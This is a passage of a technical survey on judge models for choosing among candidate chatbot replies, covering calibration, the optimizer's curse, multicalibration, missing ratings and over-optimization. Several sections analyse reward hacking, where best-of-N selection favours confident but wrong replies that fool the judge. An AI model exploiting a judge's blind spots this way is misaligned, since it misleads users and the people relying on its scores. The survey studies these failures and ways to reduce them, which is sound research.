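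Singh and colleagues report a calibration error of 0.020 for the Marformer on synthetic annotation data, where a statistical model generated the ratings. The Marformer was trained on 4,000 items and tested on 316 hidden ratings, with some human-style ratings of the test items visible to it. A version that had not seen the test items during training had an error of 0.022. A Bayesian model had an error of 0.025. It had the large advantage of knowing the correct form of the data-generating process, yet the Marformer was about as well calibrated.

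The two figures are not comparable, because the Marformer's figure pools the four score levels. Pooling can hide a large error in the expected reward. Suppose a model always predicts 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 for scores of 1 to 4, and the actual frequencies are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5. The two predictions of 0.3 correspond to frequencies of 0.1 and 0.5, which average 0.3, so the pooled calibration is perfect. But the predicted mean score is 2.5 and the actual mean is 3.1. Measuring each score separately, as Hashemi and colleagues did, would reveal the error.

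### From calibration error to reward error

Let $\varepsilon_k = E[\hat p(k)] - P(Y=k)$ be the error in the average probability of score $k$. With the raw score as the reward, the error in the average expected reward is

$$\varepsilon_1 + 2\varepsilon_2 + 3\varepsilon_3 + 4\varepsilon_4.$$

The four errors add up to zero, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. If none exceeds 0.05 in size, the worst case is −0.05 for scores of 1 and 2 and +0.05 for scores of 3 and 4. The mean score is then too high by

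$$-0.05 - 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.2.$$

On the synthetic dialogues, LLM-Rubric's satisfaction predictions have smoothed calibration errors below 0.05 at each score level, which keeps the average expected score within 0.2 of the true average. This follows because a score's smoothed calibration error is at least as large as the error in its average probability. Smoothing only moves errors to nearby predictions, and taking absolute values stops positive and negative errors from cancelling.

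The limit depends on $f$. It is 0.1 if the reward is one point for a score of at least 3. It is 0.4 if the scores are worth −3, 2, 3 and 4, because these values are farther apart.

Errors can also add up over rubric items. If all nine items had errors of up to 0.05 per score, the sum of the raw scores could be off by 1.7 points, with up to 0.2 from each of eight items and up to 0.1 from the three-answer item about the number of exchanges. The total would come close to this only if most errors had the same sign, which could happen if the LLM rater's general leniency affected every item. Dividing the total by nine puts the error back below 0.2.

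These limits apply to averages over the whole population, so they don't guarantee that a difference of more than 0.2 between two candidates is real. A much smaller error can reverse a ranking if it favours one candidate. The limits also assume that texts are drawn at random from the population the calibration test covered. Missing ratings, new kinds of text and picking the highest prediction can each create further bias.

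### Errors that cancel between groups

Suppose that long and short replies are equally common. The judge model predicts an average score of 3.2 for long replies and 3.0 for short ones, but judges actually give long replies 3.0 and short ones 3.2. The predicted and actual averages across all replies are both 3.1, but a system choosing between a typical long reply and a typical short one would send the long one and lose 0.2 points each time.

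Hashemi and colleagues caution that their calibration plots cover only the dataset as a whole, and recommend checking calibration separately for individual topics, judges and categories of user. For example, an essay grader could systematically underrate the ideas of people who write in a particular dialect.

Some group errors affect selection more than others. Candidates for the same point in a dialogue share a topic and a user, so if the model overestimates every reply on billing by 0.3, their ranking doesn't change. Such errors do matter if the system compares the expected reward with a fixed threshold, for instance to decide whether to hand the conversation to a person. For ranking, the groups to check are those that distinguish candidates, such as long and short replies, or replies with and without citations. These groups also include long replies scored by a judge who particularly dislikes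 them.

Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, even when the groups overlap. *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* (2024) describes it as unbiasedness at each predicted value and also on parts of the domain. For one score, the condition is

$$P(Y=k \mid \hat p(k)=s,\ \text{text in group } g) = s$$

for every group $g$ in the collection. The weaker condition of being right on average within each group is called multiaccuracy, which *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) describes as a relaxation of multicalibration. If it holds for every score, the earlier proof applies to each group separately, and the expected reward is unbiased within the group for every $f$. In the example above, multiaccuracy for long and short replies would remove the error.

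A multicalibration algorithm typically corrects an existing model in steps. It finds a group and a level of prediction where the observed frequency differs from the predicted one, shifts those predictions by the difference, and repeats until no large discrepancy remains. Each step also makes the model more accurate. Correcting a gap of 0.1 that affects 10% of texts lowers the average squared error by $0.1 \times 0.1^2 = 0.001$. For a yes-or-no outcome, that error lies between 0 and 1, so the algorithm can make at most 1,000 corrections of this size. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), which introduced multicalibration, likewise reports that it reduces accuracy by essentially nothing.

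The method needs enough scored texts in each group. The average judge in the LLM-Rubric training data scored about 31 dialogues. If a judge gives a certain score about half the time, a frequency estimated from 31 dialogues has a standard error of 0.09, which is too large to detect an error of 0.05 even before splitting the dialogues by length or topic. Multicalibrating whole distributions is even harder, and *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) calls it practically infeasible with more than a few classes. A designer who has settled on a reward could instead multicalibrate the predicted reward, which is a single number. Hashemi and colleagues note that algorithms for such numerical predictions exist.

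Ordinary training may sometimes be enough to calibrate a network within groups. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) derives such results for squared error and extends them to other losses, including log-loss. But LLM-Rubric's network is small, with at most 100 units in each hidden layer, and was trained on only a few hundred dialogues, so its calibration within groups needs to be tested directly.

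### Unbiased predictions of unfair judges

A predicted score is unbiased in the statistical sense if it matches the judge's actual scores on average, but the judge may still be unfair. Suppose a judge gives replies in a certain dialect half a point less than equally helpful replies in standard English. An unbiased judge model predicts the half-point deduction, and the system learns to avoid the dialect. Multicalibration doesn't correct this, even with the dialect as one of its groups, because it makes the predictions agree with the judge's scores in that group, which include the deduction.

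A judge can also be wrong about the facts. If a judge who doesn't know Azure gives a confident but false answer a 4, the correct prediction is a 4. Better calibration would make the system more reliable at finding answers that mislead this judge. Hashemi and colleagues say that their network models individual judges rather than producing ground truth, and that matching human judges does not establish whether the judges or the rubric are fair.

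Detecting such problems takes evidence beyond the same judges' scores, such as a check of the answers against documentation or a test in which judges score pairs of replies that differ only in dialect. The remedy is to change the prediction target by giving better-informed judges more weight, training the judges, or adding a rubric item on accuracy that someone with access to the facts can answer.

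## Why the highest prediction tends to be too high

Predicted rewards can be accurate on average over all replies and still be too high for the replies a system sends. The system picks the candidate with the highest prediction, and a candidate is more likely to be picked if its reward is overestimated.

Suppose the judge would give every candidate for a message 3.0 on average, and the judge model's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.4. The highest prediction will then be above 3.0 on average, even though each candidate's prediction is right on average.

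| Number of candidates | Average of the highest prediction | Average overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.23 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 3.41 | 0.41 |
| 16 | 3.71 | 0.71 |

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They described decision makers who estimate the value of several projects, choose the one with the highest estimate, and on average get less value than they estimated.

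The effect doesn't depend on normal errors or equally good candidates. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $r_k$ be the true expected reward of candidate $k$ and $\hat r_k$ its prediction, and assume that each prediction is right on average for any given true values. Let $w$ be the candidate with the highest prediction and $b$ the one that is truly best. Then

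$$\hat r_w - r_w \;\ge\; \hat r_w - r_b \;\ge\; \hat r_b - r_b.$$

The first step holds because $r_b \ge r_w$, and the second because $\hat r_w \ge \hat r_b$. The error for the truly best candidate averages zero, so the error for the winner averages at least zero.

The overstatement is largest when the candidates are equally good. If one candidate is clearly better than the rest, it usually has the highest prediction even without a lucky error. Smith and Winkler simulated three alternatives with evenly spaced true values, but a programming error made the overstatement look too small, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published corrected figures. With a prediction error of 0.4 points, the overstatement is 0.34 if the three are equally good, 0.22 if they are 0.4 points apart and 0.08 if they are 0.8 points apart. The best candidate has the highest prediction 73% of the time when the spacing is 0.4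 points and 92% of the time when it is 0.8.

### Shrinking the predictions

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat the predictions as evidence about the true rewards. The system computes the expected true reward of each candidate given all the predictions,

$$E[\,r_k \mid \hat r_1, \dots, \hat r_N\,],$$

and sends the candidate for which this is highest. Selection doesn't make these expectations too high. Once all the predictions are fixed, so is the winner, and its average true reward is exactly the number the system has computed. No other rule that uses only the predictions can do better on average, because every such rule chooses among the same expectations.

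If the true rewards and the errors are both normal and independent, the calculation is simple. The system keeps only a fraction of each prediction's distance from the average reply. With a standard deviation of $\tau$ for the true rewards and $\sigma$ for the errors, the fraction is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

Suppose the true rewards and the prediction errors both have a standard deviation of 0.4. Each prediction's distance from the average should then be multiplied by $0.16/0.32$, or one half, so when the average reply scores 3.0, a prediction of 3.8 becomes 3.4. The highest of four unshrunk predictions averages 3.58, but the reply with that prediction has an average true reward of 3.29. Selection still helps, since a random candidate would average 3.0. Always choosing the best of the four would average 3.41.

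Shrinking every prediction by the same fraction leaves the ranking unchanged, but it matters when the system compares the winner with a fixed threshold or when a developer wants to forecast how satisfied users will be. The ranking can change if some predictions are less reliable than others. Suppose one candidate is predicted to score 3.6 with an error of 0.2, and another 3.8 with an error of 0.6. With the same average and spread of true rewards as before, the first prediction shrinks to 3.48 and the second to 3.25, so the system sends the first candidate.

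As Ben-Haim notes, it is difficult to get the distributions that the calculation needs. A developer could estimate them by asking judges to score several candidates for the same message. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested a similar correction on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of its instructions, and the one that scored best on a small test set was kept if it beat the current version. Compared with every version's scores on 600 separate questions, a 16-question test set overstated the winners' advantage over the other versions by 5.0 percentage points on average. Shrinkage estimated from earlier rounds of the same run reduced this error to 0.6 points.

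The corrected rules for accepting a new version gave less inflated estimates, but over whole runs their final results were no better than those of the simple rule of accepting any apparent improvement.

### Why calibrating each candidate separately is not enough

A judge model trained by maximum likelihood already shrinks its predictions somewhat toward the mean, because maximum likelihood favours calibration. But the shrinkage that suits replies drawn from all dialogues can be too little for candidates within one dialogue.

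Suppose true rewards have a variance of 0.48 between dialogues, because some questions are easier to answer well, and 0.16 between candidates for the same message. The model's evidence about each candidate has an independent error with a variance of 0.16. For a reply drawn from all dialogues, the right fraction is $0.64/0.80 = 0.8$. Between candidates for the same message it is one half, as before. A model that uses 0.8 is perfectly calibrated for single replies, but with four candidates it predicts that the winner will be 0.47 points above the overall average, when the true figure is 0.29. The other candidates' predictions can help correct this error, because if they are all low, the question is probably hard and the winner is probably worse than its own prediction suggests.

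The system still sends the right reply in that example, but calibrated predictions can also lead it to send the wrong one every time. Suppose the reward is 1 if the judge is satisfied and 0 otherwise, and half the users are beginners and half are experts. Candidate 1 is a list of commands, from which the judge model can't infer which kind of user is asking. Candidate 2 is an explanation, and the model correctly predicts the chance that it will satisfy the judge.

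| User | Candidate 1: predicted | Candidate 1: true | Candidate 2: predicted | Candidate 2: true | Reply sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Expert | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2 |

Every prediction is calibrated. Replies with a prediction of 0.5 satisfy the judge half the time, since their actual rates of 0.3 and 0.7 average 0.5, and the predictions of 0.4 and 0.6 are exactly right. But the system sends the worse reply to both beginners and experts. Its average reward is 0.45, compared with 0.50 for choosing at random and 0.55 for always sending the better reply. The predictions for the replies it sends average 0.55, which matches the best possible reward, so the system would appear to be doing as well as possible.

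Selection needs predictions that are right given the predictions for all the candidates:

$$E[\,R_k \mid \hat r_1, \dots, \hat r_N\,] = \hat r_k \quad \text{for every } k,$$

where $R_k$ is the reward candidate $k$ would actually earn. The example violates this condition because candidate 2's prediction reveals whether candidate 1's chance is 0.3 or 0.7. When the condition holds, Smith and Winkler's remedy has nothing left to correct. The highest prediction is right on average, and no other use of the predictions gives a better choice. A calibration plot for single texts can't test this condition, because it leaves out the other candidates.

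### Decision calibration

Testing the condition for every combination of predictions would take a lot of data. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, propose a weaker requirement called decision calibration, which concerns only differences in predictions that could change a decision. Suppose someone chooses actions by a rule that is optimal for one loss function in a given set. Decision calibration requires the average loss calculated from the predictions to equal the actual average loss for every such rule.

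Zhao and colleagues prove that this guarantees that the predicted loss is right on average for the actions chosen, and that no rule designed for another loss function in the set would do better. They also show that the requirement is met exactly when the errors in the predicted probabilities average zero within each group of cases where the rule chooses the same action.

For reply selection with one fixed reward, a simpler version is enough:

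$$E[\,\hat r_j - R_j \mid \text{the system sends } i\,] = 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

When the system sends candidate $i$, the average prediction for $i$ is at least as high as the average prediction for $j$. Both averages match the true average rewards, so sending $j$ in all those cases instead could not improve the average reward. The example with beginners and experts fails this check because, when the system sends candidate 1, the average prediction for it is 0.5 but its true average is 0.3.

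Zhao and colleagues' recalibration algorithm finds a grouping with large errors, shifts the predictions in each group by that group's average error, and repeats. Here it would lower candidate 1's prediction to 0.3 for beginners and raise it to 0.7 for experts. The system would then choose correctly for both and score 0.55.

In real dialogues the numbering of candidates is arbitrary, so a developer could instead group replies by rank and compare predicted and actual rewards at each rank. In the example, the top-ranked replies have an average predicted reward of 0.55 and an average actual reward of 0.45. The second-ranked replies have an average predicted reward of 0.45 and an average actual reward of 0.55.

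Decision calibration requires a number of samples that grows only polynomially with the number of actions and possible outcomes, whereas calibrating whole distributions can take exponentially many. However, *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that decision calibration is computationally inefficient, even with only two actions. That result covers a whole class of loss functions, but a developer who has settled on one reward and one selection rule only has to compare a few averages.

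Zhao and colleagues tested their method on a classifier that sorts images of skin lesions into seven categories, for a hospital deciding whether to treat. Before recalibration, the hospital's actual loss was generally much greater than the loss it would have predicted. Afterwards the two almost matched. On 500 randomly generated loss functions with three possible actions, recalibration made the loss estimates much more accurate but improved the decisions only slightly. They also warn that their guarantees apply to the average loss over a population, not to the loss for any one patient.

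### Errors that cancel

An error that is the same for every candidate in a context doesn't change which one the system sends, as with the overrated replies on billing. A good choice therefore doesn't require unbiased predictions, and the example with beginners and experts shows that unbiased predictions don't guarantee one either. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves more generally that a reward model is optimal for best-of-N if it ranks all outputs correctly, whatever values it assigns.

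Shared errors don't contribute to the optimizer's curse either. In an example from Smith and Winkler, two alternatives are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high in 75% of cases, so on average the winner's estimate is too high by half that amount. If both errors always have the same sign, the winner's estimate is too high or too low equally often, so its average error is zero.

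A judge's accuracy over a whole dataset can overstate how well it chooses among responses to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts and compared its scores with the dataset's reference scores. The correlation was 0.47 over all responses but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt, because 81% of the variance in the reference scores was between prompts. Choosing the response GPT-5 scored highest gave 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given.

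With normal errors and no ties, that percentage should equal the correlation within prompts. The winner's average lead in predicted score grows with $N$ exactly as a perfect selector's lead in true score would, and the correlation is the fraction of the winner's lead that also appears in its true score. Landesberg's results for five other LLM raters on 500 of the prompts are close to this equality.

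| LLM rater | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Landesberg also recalibrated the scores with functions that never reverse the order of two scores. The overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but the share of possible improvement fell by 0.3 percentage points. Recalibrating this way can make a forecast more accurate without making the system choose better replies.

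### Over-optimization as the number of candidates grows

If prediction errors are normally distributed with the same spread for every candidate, sampling more candidates always helps. In the shrinkage example, the winner's true reward rises from 3.29 with four candidates to 3.50 with 16, although the prediction also overstates it by more. Sampling more candidates makes the chosen reply worse only if errors are much larger for some kinds of reply than for others.

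Suppose half of the replies a model writes are adequate, with a true reward of 3.0, and 49% are good, with 3.5. The judge model predicts both rewards correctly. The remaining 1% are confident but wrong. Their true reward is 1.5, but the judge model predicts 3.8.

| Number of candidates | Average predicted reward of the winner | Average true reward of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.25 | 3.23 |
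| 4 | 3.48 | 3.39 |
| 16 | 3.54 | 3.20 |
| 64 | 3.64 | 2.55 |

For a typical reply, the prediction is only 0.02 too high on average. With four candidates, selection mostly replaces adequate replies with good ones. With 16, there is a 15% chance that the sample contains a wrong reply, which is then selected because its predicted score is the highest, and the average score of the selected replies falls below that of a random reply. Researchers call this over-optimization or reward hacking.

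Theory confirms that a small average error offers little protection. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs cases in which the reward lost by best-of-N, compared with the best available policy, is at least

$$(1 - e^{-3})\,\sqrt{\frac{N \varepsilon^2}{32}},$$

where $\varepsilon^2$ is the reward model's mean squared error on typical replies. Quadrupling $N$ doubles this bound. A reply with a probability of $3/N$ adds little to the average error even if its own error is large, but it has a 95% chance of appearing among $N$ samples.

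*Whether or Where?* (2026) considers normally distributed errors whose size depends on the true reward. As the number of candidates $N$ grows without limit, the winner's true reward approaches the level at which the errors are largest. If the errors are largest for poor replies, the system does worse than random selection. This matters less at small $N$, because every reply comes from the same language model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the chance of finding a rare exploit depends on how likely the model is to produce it and on the number of draws. A kind of reply that makes up 1% of the model's output can't make up more than 4% of the winners when $N$ is 4.

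*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that the winner's true reward changes direction at most once as $N$ grows. It can therefore rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall steadily.

They state this for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose one reply in 10,000 in the example were excellent, with a true and predicted reward of 4.0. The average would rise until $N$ was about 4, fall for several hundred candidates, and rise again once the sample was large enough to include an excellent reply. A developer who tests only a few values of $N$ could therefore mistake the first peak for the highest. The theorem's conclusion holds if the true reward rises with the prediction up to some point and falls beyond it.

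Over-optimization also occurs with real reward models. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used Llama 3.2 3B to write up to 512 answers to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They then used an open reward model to choose among the answers. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

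### Choosing less aggressively

The simplest remedy is to use fewer candidates. Another is soft best-of-N, which picks candidate $k$ at random with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda \hat r_k}$. A small $\lambda$ makes the choice almost random, and a very large one gives ordinary best-of-N. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune method finds the best $N$ or $\lambda$ using a set of replies with both predicted and true rewards.

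In one of their experiments, the predicted reward was correct except for the top few percent of 60,000 responses to a prompt, where higher predictions meant lower true rewards. From about 50 candidates, soft selection with the best $\lambda$ raised the true reward by 10% over best-of-N, even when only the top 5% were affected. They also trained small reward models on preference labels from a larger one, in some cases with 25% label noise. When the true reward rose and then fell, a well-chosen $N$ or $\lambda$ kept it at its peak. When predictions and true rewards disagreed from the start, not selecting at all worked best.

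Soft selection helped less in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of models that control robots. With 75 candidates, moderate values of the parameter worked better than always taking the top candidate, but no single value was best for both outcome measures under every type of error.

Khalaf and colleagues' approach treats all high predictions as equally suspect. Yu and colleagues instead subtract a penalty from each candidate's predicted reward, based on how unusual the candidate is. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical replies. The network's error tends to be large on unusual replies, and the penalty is a multiple of that error. With this penalty, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512 candidates.

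On BigBench-Hard, for which the penalty network had no training examples, the combination fell from 18.5% to 11.0%. The penalty alone reached 22.9% at its peak and 22.1% with 512 candidates. The reward model evidently hurt performance there, and the penalty only partly offset the harm. All these tasks have correct answers, so the results may not apply to judges' opinions of a dialogue.

Such a penalty should depend on how far the predicted mean score might be wrong, which a judge model's score distribution does not measure. If half of similar replies receive a 2 and half a 4, a prediction that gives each score a probability of one half is exactly right, and so is its mean of 3. A developer could estimate the possible error in the mean by training several judge models on different samples of the data and measuring how much their predictions disagree.

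### Staying close to typical replies

Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, combine best-of-N with reference-based MBR decoding. Their rule, MBR-BoN, sends

$$\hat c = \arg\max_{c} \Big[ R(x, c) + \beta\, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{c'} U(c, c') \Big],$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score, $U$ measures how similar two replies are, and the sum runs over all the candidates. Setting $\beta$ to 0 gives best-of-N, and a very large $\beta$ gives MBR decoding.

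The second term favours replies near the centre of the sample. Jinnai and colleagues prove that maximizing it alone picks the reply with the smallest Wasserstein distance to the sample, which here is the reply's average dissimilarity to the sampled replies. They prefer this term to a penalty based on the language model's probabilities, because such a penalty can treat "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" as entirely different. In their experiments, a probability-based penalty mostly failed to improve on best-of-N.

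The experiments tested MBR-BoN on one set of general instructions and two sets of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, with up to 128 candidates. Three reward models selected responses, and a stronger one called Eurus graded them. On the general instructions, the selecting models' rankings correlated only weakly with those of Eurus (0.32 to 0.40). MBR-BoN beat both best-of-N and MBR decoding in most settings.

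The best value of $\beta$ ranged from 0.05 to 20, depending on the dataset and reward model, so a developer has to tune it. Ten instructions were enough to find a value that beat best-of-N. The method also needs a similarity score for every pair of candidates. The results were not graded by people.

Typical replies are not always good ones. In Eikema and colleagues' router example, the second term in MBR-BoN would again favour the mixed reply, and the judge model would have to predict a score low enough to outweigh that term for the reply not to be chosen.

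### Recalibrating on selected replies

A developer can also measure the overstatement by running the selection rule on a set of dialogues, asking judges to score the selected responses, and comparing these scores with the predictions. The scores have to be new. In an example from *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026), every policy is equally good, but a model that both chooses the policy and evaluates it still predicts a gain. In Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring the first and last versions of the instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported improvement, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 percentage points.

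If individual judge scores vary around their predictions with a standard deviation of 0.8, the average error for 400 winners has a standard error of 0.04. That is precise enough to detect an overstatement of 0.17, as in the earlier example with four candidates. Subtracting the measured overstatement from the winner's prediction corrects the forecast. To improve the choice too, the developer needs scores for some of the losing candidates, because the winners' scores alone can't reveal that the second-ranked reply is often better. The correction applies only to the number of candidates used in the test, because the overstatement changes with $N$.

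Scoring winners is also an efficient way to find the replies that cause over-optimization. In the example where 1% of replies are confident but wrong, about 15 of every 100 winners from samples of 16 would be such replies, compared with about one in 100 randomly chosen replies.

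## When the training data do not match the candidates

A judge model learns from texts that people have already scored, but it has to predict scores for replies that nobody has read. It can fit its training scores well and still predict the candidates' scores badly. This can happen because the scores missing from the data may not be missing at random, because people may have scored something other than a single reply, or because the replies or the people scoring them may have changed since.

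### Missing ratings

In the LLM-Rubric training data, each conversation has scores from at most three of the 24 judges, so about seven-eighths of the possible human scores are missing. Whether such gaps bias a judge model depends on how they arose. Singh and colleagues distinguish three standard cases:

- Scores are missing completely at random if the pattern of gaps doesn't depend on any score. Drawing the judges for each text by lot has this effect.
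- Scores are missing at random if the pattern may depend on the scores that people collected, but not on the missing ones. This happens when a developer asks for a second score only if the first was high.
- Scores are missing not at random if the pattern depends on the missing scores themselves, for instance because dissatisfied users tend to skip the question.

A model can learn something false even from data that are missing at random. In an example from Singh and colleagues, each text has two scores of 0 or 1. The first is always collected, and the second is much more likely to be collected when the first is 1, say 90% of the time, compared with 10% when the first is 0.

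| First score | Second score | True share of texts | Chance of collecting the second score | Share of texts with both scores collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |

Among all texts with a second score of 0, the first score is 0 with probability $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$. Among those with both scores available to the model, the probability is only $0.04/0.13 \approx 0.31$. A model trained to predict a hidden first score from the second will therefore learn 0.31. Predicting the second score from the first avoids this error, because when the first score is 0, the second is 0 in 80% of all texts and also in $0.04/0.05 = 80\%$ of the texts with both scores available.

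One correction is to weight each training example by 1 divided by its chance of being collected. The 0.04 becomes $0.04/0.1 = 0.4$ and the 0.09 becomes $0.09/0.9 = 0.1$, which restores the true probability of 0.8. Weighting also makes the estimate noisier. A sample of 1,000 texts would contain about 130 examples with a second score of 0, but after weighting they would be only as informative as about 61 equally weighted ones. The correction requires knowing the collection chances, which Singh and colleagues point out are usually unknown, although a developer who wrote the collection rule could record them.

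An alternative is imputation, or filling in the missing scores. The model first learns to predict the second score from the first, which is the safe direction. It then draws a value for each missing second score and trains on the completed table. About 400 of the 500 texts with a first score of 0 would have a second score of 0, as would about 100 of the 500 texts with a first score of 1, so the model would again learn 0.8. Singh and colleagues plan to use the Marformer for imputation in later work. Their current training method does neither and assumes that scores are missing completely at random.

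In reply selection, the judge model predicts human scores from an LLM rater's answers, which are never missing. Given enough data, missing human scores do no harm if which ones are missing depends only on those answers. They can do harm if it depends on another person's score. Suppose a developer asks a second judge to score a text only when the first judge disliked it. Among texts with the same LLM answers, the second judge then sees mostly those with faults that the LLM rater missed. LLM-Rubric's network, which receives only the LLM's answers, would therefore underestimate the scores the second judge would give to texts in general.

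Neither correction works for scores missing not at random unless the developer knows something beyond the data. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied, 10% of the satisfied ones click thumbs-up, and 30% of the dissatisfied ones click thumbs-down. Then 57% of the clicks are positive. But the clicks would look the same if only 57% of users were satisfied and everyone had a 14% chance of clicking. Hashemi and colleagues avoid the problem by treating "no click" as an answer for the network to predict, but the developer then has to choose a reward for "no click".

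Singh and colleagues concede that they have not verified their assumption for the LLM-Rubric data. Hashemi and colleagues assigned judges at random, which supports the assumption, but only if the scores had no influence on which questionnaires stayed in the data. One rule came close to breaking this condition. Judges who thought that a text wasn't a conversation between a user and an assistant answered no further questions, which removed nine of the 750 questionnaires, too few to matter much.

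The bias may also be small in practice. When Singh and colleagues trained the Marformer on synthetic data with about half the values missing at random, but not completely at random, its performance relative to the classical methods was much the same as before.

### Items that don't apply

A score can also be missing because the question doesn't apply to the text. Judges answer "NA" to LLM-Rubric's four questions about references if a conversation has none. Hashemi and colleagues leave these answers out of the training data. They also skip the four questions when they prompt the LLM rater, and enter zeros in place of its probabilities.

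This works well enough for predicting overall satisfaction, since the zeros indicate that there are no references. It causes trouble when the reward adds up all nine items. The network has no "NA" option, so it assigns probabilities to citation accuracy scores of 1 to 4 even for a candidate without references. That output was never trained on texts without references, and no judge would score their citation accuracy. The system should replace this prediction with a value the designer has chosen.

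That value can determine which candidate is selected. Suppose candidate H has references and candidate J has none. On the five items that always apply, H has a total expected score of 15 and J has 16. H also has an expected score of 3 on each of the four items about references.

| Treatment of J's four missing items | H | J | Reply sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count each as 0 | 27 | 16 | H |
| Count each as 1, the lowest score | 27 | 20 | H |
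| Count each as 2.5, the middle of the scale | 27 | 26 | H |
| Count each as 3, the same as H's | 27 | 28 | J |
| Average over the items that apply | 3.0 | 3.2 | J |

The choice switches at a value of 2.75. Scoring data on the four items cannot determine this value, because nobody scores the references of a reply that has none. The value depends on how much worse off a user is without references, which a designer could estimate by asking judges to choose between pairs of replies like H and J.

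Averaging over the applicable items has the same effect as giving each of J's missing items J's own average of 3.2. It also favours leaving out weak references. If H's references had scored 2 each, H would have averaged 2.56 with them and 3.0 without them.

Sometimes judges disagree about whether an item applies. The judge model can then predict "NA" as a fifth answer, and the item contributes

$$\sum_{k=1}^{4} \hat p(k)\, f(k) + \hat p(\text{NA})\, f(\text{NA})$$

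to the expected reward, which remains additive.

### Whole conversations and single replies

The LLM-Rubric judges scored finished conversations, but a system that selects replies has to give the judge model a conversation that is still going on. A model trained on finished conversations may predict lower scores because the ending is missing. This could change the ranking, since a clarifying question leaves a conversation more obviously unfinished than an answer does, and its predicted score may fall further.

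Items about the whole conversation can also hide differences between candidates, because a reply's effect on the score depends on earlier turns. On LLM-Rubric's conciseness item, a conversation scores 2 if more than half of the assistant's turns could have been shorter, and 3 if half or fewer could have been. Suppose the assistant has already taken four turns, one of them too long. After a fifth turn, either one or two of the five will be too long, so a judge following the rubric gives a 3 whether the new turn is short or long. If two of the earlier turns had been too long, a short fifth turn would keep the score at 3 and a long one would lower it to 2.

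Asking judges to score individual replies, as LaMDA's crowdworkers did, solves both problems, but these scores don't measure what a reply leads to later. A direct answer may score higher than a clarifying question yet leave the user with the wrong solution five turns later.

### Rewards that look ahead

Let $z$ be the rest of the conversation after candidate $c$. The long-run reward of $c$ is an average over possible continuations,

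$$E_{z}\big[R(x, c, z)\big],$$

where $R$ now scores the whole conversation. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, estimate this by having one language model play the user for a few more turns. Their $R$ adds up success at the task and an LLM rater's score for how engaging the conversation is, with a penalty for length.

In one example, a user asks for a function that uses a particular software library to split a text file into words. Response A writes the code immediately and makes several assumptions, such as that common words should be removed. Response B asks what the user wants. An LLM rater that scored immediate helpfulness preferred A. The reward for task success alone was zero for both, since A's code was wrong and B had no code yet. With two or three simulated turns, B's reward was much higher than A's.

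Wu and colleagues used this reward to train Llama 3.1 8B. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an AI assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%, compared with the original model. On a document-editing task with simulated users, the reward worked better with simulated future turns than without them. In a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but it also did so on 28% of clear questions, up from 10%.

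*Preference Tree Optimization* (Baruch, Butman and colleagues, 2026) made a more direct comparison in a form of counselling called motivational interviewing. At each turn, a model playing the therapist wrote several candidate replies. GPT-3.5 filled in two questionnaires about the conversation, either straight after each candidate or after five more simulated messages. The best and worst candidates became training examples. Over seven rounds of training, the highest average score was 3.78 without the extra messages and 3.98 with them, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

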